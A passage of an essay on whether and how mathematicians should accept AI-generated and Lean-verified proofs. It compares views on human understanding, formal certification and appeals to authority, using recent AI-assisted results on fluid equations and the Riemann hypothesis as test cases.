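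### A person who understands the argument

A second group of mathematicians would accept any amount of AI involvement, provided a named person understands the result and takes responsibility for it. Feng and colleagues followed this rule. People wrote the final version of every paper, even when the AI had contributed enough that a human would have been named an author. They reason that an author is accountable for the whole paper, including whether it properly credits earlier work, which a formal proof cannot guarantee. The Leiden Declaration takes the same position on authorship.

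Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they are able to give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to others. DeMillo and Lipton similarly challenge AI companies to choose one theorem, submit an abstract for a short talk at an American Mathematical Society meeting, and send someone to explain the proof and take questions from the floor. The society accepts nearly all reasonable abstracts for these talks, so a company could do this.

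A phone call in September 2026 shows what such a person adds. Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved, with significant input from AI, that solutions of several fluid equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. After they had spent weeks reworking the arguments into an acceptable form, Buckmaster explained the key ideas to Tao (2026). The proof builds a solution in stages, each adding a small, rapidly varying wave. The slower part of the flow amplifies the wave exponentially until it dominates, just in time for the next stage. Tao called the conversation "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities". The Lean code for the same result could confirm the theorem, but a mathematician would have a hard time finding these ideas in it.

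But this rule tests the author more than the proof. Kempe could presumably have given a clear talk on his proof of the four-colour theorem, yet the error in it went unnoticed for 11 years. In Buzzard's discussion, Rute raised a related worry that an author might rewrite an AI's proof in their own words and only think they understand it. This is most likely when mathematicians use AI to work outside their own field, where they can be amazed by a routine argument or fail to notice that an argument is bad.

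The rule would also keep out some correct results. Several people who submitted AI-written solutions to Erdős problems admitted that they could not judge the solutions. They could look for an expert to take over, but experts are already short of time. A talk is a good test of who should be named on a paper, but someone else still needs to check the proof.

### A formal proof for AI-written text

Buzzard began his discussion with a slide from a talk by Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University. Riehl proposed that mathematicians should not accept AI-generated text as a proof until a proof assistant has certified it. She meant the slide to be provocative but was happy to defend it as a preliminary proposal.

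Riehl deliberately set a higher standard for AI than for people. She argued that a human proof has more evidence behind it than appears on the page. The author can often supply a missing step, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. Tao added that people learn from failed attempts, and that some of what they learn shapes the order of the argument or the choice of notation. AI-generated text can look the same without any such evidence or experience behind it.

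Some arithmetic supports the double standard, because the same careful reading can justify different amounts of confidence in a human proof and an AI proof. Suppose a referee accepts every sound proof and one flawed proof in five. If 95 percent of the human proofs submitted are sound, then 99 percent of those accepted are sound. In First Proof's second batch, only half of the AI solutions that were not declared partial passed. At that rate, only 83 percent of the AI proofs the same referee accepted would be sound. The 95 percent is a guess and newer models do much better, so the gap may now be smaller.

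Chow's main objection was that human proofs and AI proofs can't be cleanly separated. Chow had once served on a committee that awarded a prize to a proof of the q-TSPP conjecture, a statement about counting symmetric stacks of cubes. The proof depended on a notebook for Mathematica, a commercial program whose source code outsiders cannot read, and Chow had to email one of the authors for a crucial missing part. Riehl's rule might have meant declaring that it was not a proof. Doron Zeilberger's computer, which he lists as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, has also produced mathematical text for years. Chow still came to think that a double standard might be useful, because mathematicians who see no point in proof assistants might adopt them as a defence against bad AI proofs.

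Eric Vergo, an engineer who had left Apple for mathematics, then showed that the rule might guarantee little. Over about a week, Vergo had Claude Code spend around 100 hours writing more than 3,000 lines of Lean about Chebyshev polynomials and roots of unity. The code compiled, but Vergo, a self-described well-intentioned amateur, did not understand some of the statements and could not judge whether the result was a legitimate formal proof. The accompanying research paper, documentation and polished web page contained broken links and faulty citations. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, responded that such projects should not count unless they state their main theorem in a single file that imports only Mathlib.

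Formalization reduces how much people have to read, but someone still has to read the rest. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (El Louadi, 2026) measured this reduction for OpenAI's ten August results. The formal proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1, so a reader can skip more than 99 percent of the material. But the remainder contains 218 definitions written for the project, and only an expert can judge whether they mean what they should.

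El Louadi contrasts these results with OpenAI's counterexample on unit distances. Five mathematicians published a human-verified version of it on the day of the announcement, and it entered the literature within weeks. Four weeks after the August release, people were still disputing whether one of the ten formalizations meant what OpenAI said it did. El Louadi considers the difference structural. One dispute among ten results is weak evidence for that, though it is consistent with the problems others have found in formal statements.

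When Riehl made her proposal, Chow could point to two mathematicians who had struggled for several days to prove in Lean something that a combinatorics paper would state without proof. AI systems now formalize whole papers, so authors can comply much more easily, but the formal proof may no longer follow the text. ChatGPT, for example, corrected a wrong factorization without saying so when it translated a proof into Lean. Riehl wanted to protect the literature from plausible but wrong writing, and a formal proof that takes a different route doesn't check the writing. Her rule would also need to require that the formal proof follow the written argument.

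### A proof that nobody understands

William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century, wrote in 1994 that mathematicians should measure their success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". Tao turns this into a sequence of stages:

1. Someone solves the problem.
2. Someone verifies the solution.
3. The authors explain it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
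5. It enters the textbooks in its natural generality, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

AI already speeds up the first two stages and may eventually help with the third. Tao thinks the last two will remain slow because they depend on many people reaching agreement. He concludes that mathematicians should regard a proof as incomplete until someone can explain it properly, even if a computer has verified it.

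In the lecture *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) argues that solving problems was a good proxy for deeper goals as long as proofs were scarce. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain why by distinguishing a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can use. Until recently the two came together, because nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

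De Toffoli and Duede, responding to the news about the Navier–Stokes equations, reject Buckmaster's comparison of that news to Garry Kasparov's loss to the chess computer Deep Blue. They argue that a chess program only has to win, whereas a certificate gives mathematicians an answer but not yet a solution. They also recognize the opposite failure, a grand idea with too little proof, and give Thurston as their example. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that the proofs in his work on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces were so incomplete that the work could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration".

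People who struggle with a proof can also discover that they have been asking the wrong question. DeMillo and Lipton cite Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count the corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubical hole sealed inside it gives 4. Mathematicians argued about such cases for a century and ended up with much better definitions. A certificate for the formula as Euler understood it would have been correct, since he had only convex solids in mind, but nobody would have learned about frames from it. In Buzzard's discussion, Joseph Myers similarly argued that an AI might produce a thousand proofs from an awkward definition without flagging the problem, whereas a person who kept running into the same inconvenience would want to change the definition.

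Tao worries that an undigested solution can do active harm by "contaminating" a problem. Once an answer exists, fewer people may work on the question, and the methods they would have invented never appear. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and there are examples against it. DeMillo and Lipton, who share the worry, note that Erdős and Atle Selberg still found an elementary proof of the prime number theorem half a century after the first proof. Other mathematicians admired the result.

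Calling an unexplained proof "incomplete" also confuses the proof with its reception. Almgren's 1,728-page paper was already a proof before anyone finished reading it. Understanding also comes in degrees. Mathematicians understand the strategy behind the four-colour theorem very well but leave the hundreds of cases to a computer. Vergo argued that insight from the search need not disappear when a machine does the work, because an AI system can record every step, including the kinds of failed attempts that people forget. Tao agreed that AlphaEvolve's intermediate attempts were in some ways more interesting than its final results. Outsiders can learn from such records only if the company releases them.

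An unexplained proof is an unfinished contribution. People can use the theorem with as much confidence as the evidence for it warrants, but most of the work that Thurston valued, helping people understand the mathematics, remains to be done. Whoever does that work deserves a good part of the credit.

### Whether a Lean check is an appeal to authority

The four-colour theorem started a version of this argument among philosophers. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof should be convincing, formalizable and surveyable. A proof is surveyable if a person can go through all of it. Nobody could do that with the computations in Appel and Haken's proof, so Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians who accepted the theorem had changed their idea of proof to admit something like experimental evidence.

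Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius named Simon. Simon begins by proving theorems in the ordinary way, then announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone to survey. The Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, except that we have better grounds for trusting the computer.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable is not part of what makes it a proof, so a new way of checking does not change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians already rely on experience when they trust a long hand calculation. Both replies seem right, and they also apply to Lean.

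Kenny Easwaran's *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) offers a more precise criterion. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert would be convinced just by considering its steps. Suppose an author falsely claims that 91 is prime because it passed the test described earlier for five random bases, 9, 10, 12, 16 and 17. A reader can confirm all five results. A composite number passes for at most a quarter of bases, so the chance that it passes for five random ones is at most about 0.1 percent. But 91 passes for 18 of its 90 bases, and the author deliberately picked the five smallest, leaving out 1, which every number passes. The reader has to take the author's word that the bases were random, so the argument is not transferable.

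A Lean proof can be checked without knowing how the author found it, because the file contains every step. But no expert can read 17 million lines, so in practice experts rely on the output of a program that has checked them. Readers still have to trust that output, although anyone can have the proof checked again on another computer.

In an essay for Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman calls relying on Lean's verification "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but would claim to know them only after studying them and becoming convinced. One example, which Friedman takes from the mathematician David Bessis, is that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who doubts this and tries to imagine a third point soon sees why there cannot be one, so the doubt leads to conviction. Friedman describes Lean as a mechanical sceptic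 that can reject a bad step, but finds its certificate an unsatisfying substitute for a person's own doubts.

By that standard, mathematicians do not know most of the theorems they cite, including those in refereed journals. Comparing two things a reader might trust is therefore more useful.

| | A referee's approval | A Lean check |
|---|---|---|
| What the reader relies on | The care of an anonymous expert | The software, the computer and whoever reports the result |
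| Whether others can repeat it | Only by refereeing the paper again | Yes, with enough computing power, and with different checkers |
| What it covers | The argument as far as the referee went, and usually its novelty and interest | Whether the code proves the formal statement |
| How it tends to fail | The referee gets tired or trusts a famous author | The checker has a bug, or the formal statement has the wrong meaning |

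Someone who runs the check relies on an instrument, as an astronomer relies on a telescope. People who only read about the result rely on other people's word, which is closer to what Friedman describes. But while the Martians had nobody to compare with Simon, strangers with no stake in the theorem can repeat the check and contradict the report in public.

DeMillo and Lipton object that every check relies on something else that must be trusted. A reader of a Lean proof must trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath, and Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can hide malicious behaviour that appears nowhere in a program's source code. The objection is correct, but it is a reason to use several checkers and compilers, as people now do. The checker nanoda and Lean's kernel had different bugs, although DeMillo and Lipton blame the false disproof of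 the Collatz conjecture on blind spots that the two shared. Relying on referees raises the same problem, since nobody checks the referee.

### Testing the views on the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof appeared two days after DeMillo and Lipton's paper, and on the same day as two other AI-assisted results, both about fluids that break down with no outside force acting on them. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists the three in order of how "digested" they were. All three came with Lean proofs, so they differ mainly in what a person can read. The table applies each view to all three.

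| View | Euler equations: a human-readable proof | Navier–Stokes equations: a rough paper with a clear strategy | Riemann hypothesis: Lean code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only correctness counts | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A named person must understand it | Accept | Accept if the authors can explain it all | Not yet |
| AI-written text needs a formal proof | Accept | Accept | Accept, since there is no text to certify |
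| It must also be understood by others | Well on the way | Partly | Barely begun |

Torres reports that Alpöge did not publish a paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 12 years to read at ten pages an hour for 40 hours a week. Alpöge guided the overall approach but has not yet mastered much of the mathematics that Claude used, so he would not pass Tao's test of giving an expert-level talk on the whole proof. Releasing only the code was reasonable because it let others check the theorem without giving them a paper that no author could defend.

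The argument starts from a method that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for counting the solutions of certain equations in arithmetic modulo a prime. He constructed a polynomial that vanishes repeatedly at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes m times at each of N solutions, N is at most D/m. For example, (x − 1)³(x − 2)³ has degree 6 and vanishes three times at each of two points. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. The new proof replaces repeated vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

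Rubinstein has gone furthest towards a readable account. He posted a 164-page guide, written with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, the day after the release, and a 265-page version a day later. The guide covers only the original hypothesis, about the zeta function, and he tries to use the language of classical number theory. He derives the hypothesis from a main inequality, which bounds a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that he proves from published theorems. He does not prove the main inequality, but reduces it to thirteen further hypotheses in classical terms, none of which he proves outright. He states which ingredients he takes from the Lean code, and works through the simplest case in full.

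If Rubinstein's guide were presented as a proof, Riehl's rule would exclude it, because AI helped write it and it has no formal proof of its own. Yet the guide is more useful to a number theorist than the code that satisfies the rule. The rule makes sense for texts presented as proofs, but mathematicians should not extend it to drafts with acknowledged gaps.

The first week also suggests that an unreadable proof can still be a useful starting point. Sernau's team cut the code to less than half a percent of its original length in five days. The formal proof made this far easier, because Lean could confirm after each change that the same five theorems still followed. Anyone shortening an unverified 250,000-page manuscript would have had no such test and might have removed something essential without noticing.

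Understanding the argument will still take much longer than checking it did. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects distilling its ideas to take years. Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses give a rough way to track progress. Each time somebody proves one in readable form, readers have to rely on Lean for less of the argument.
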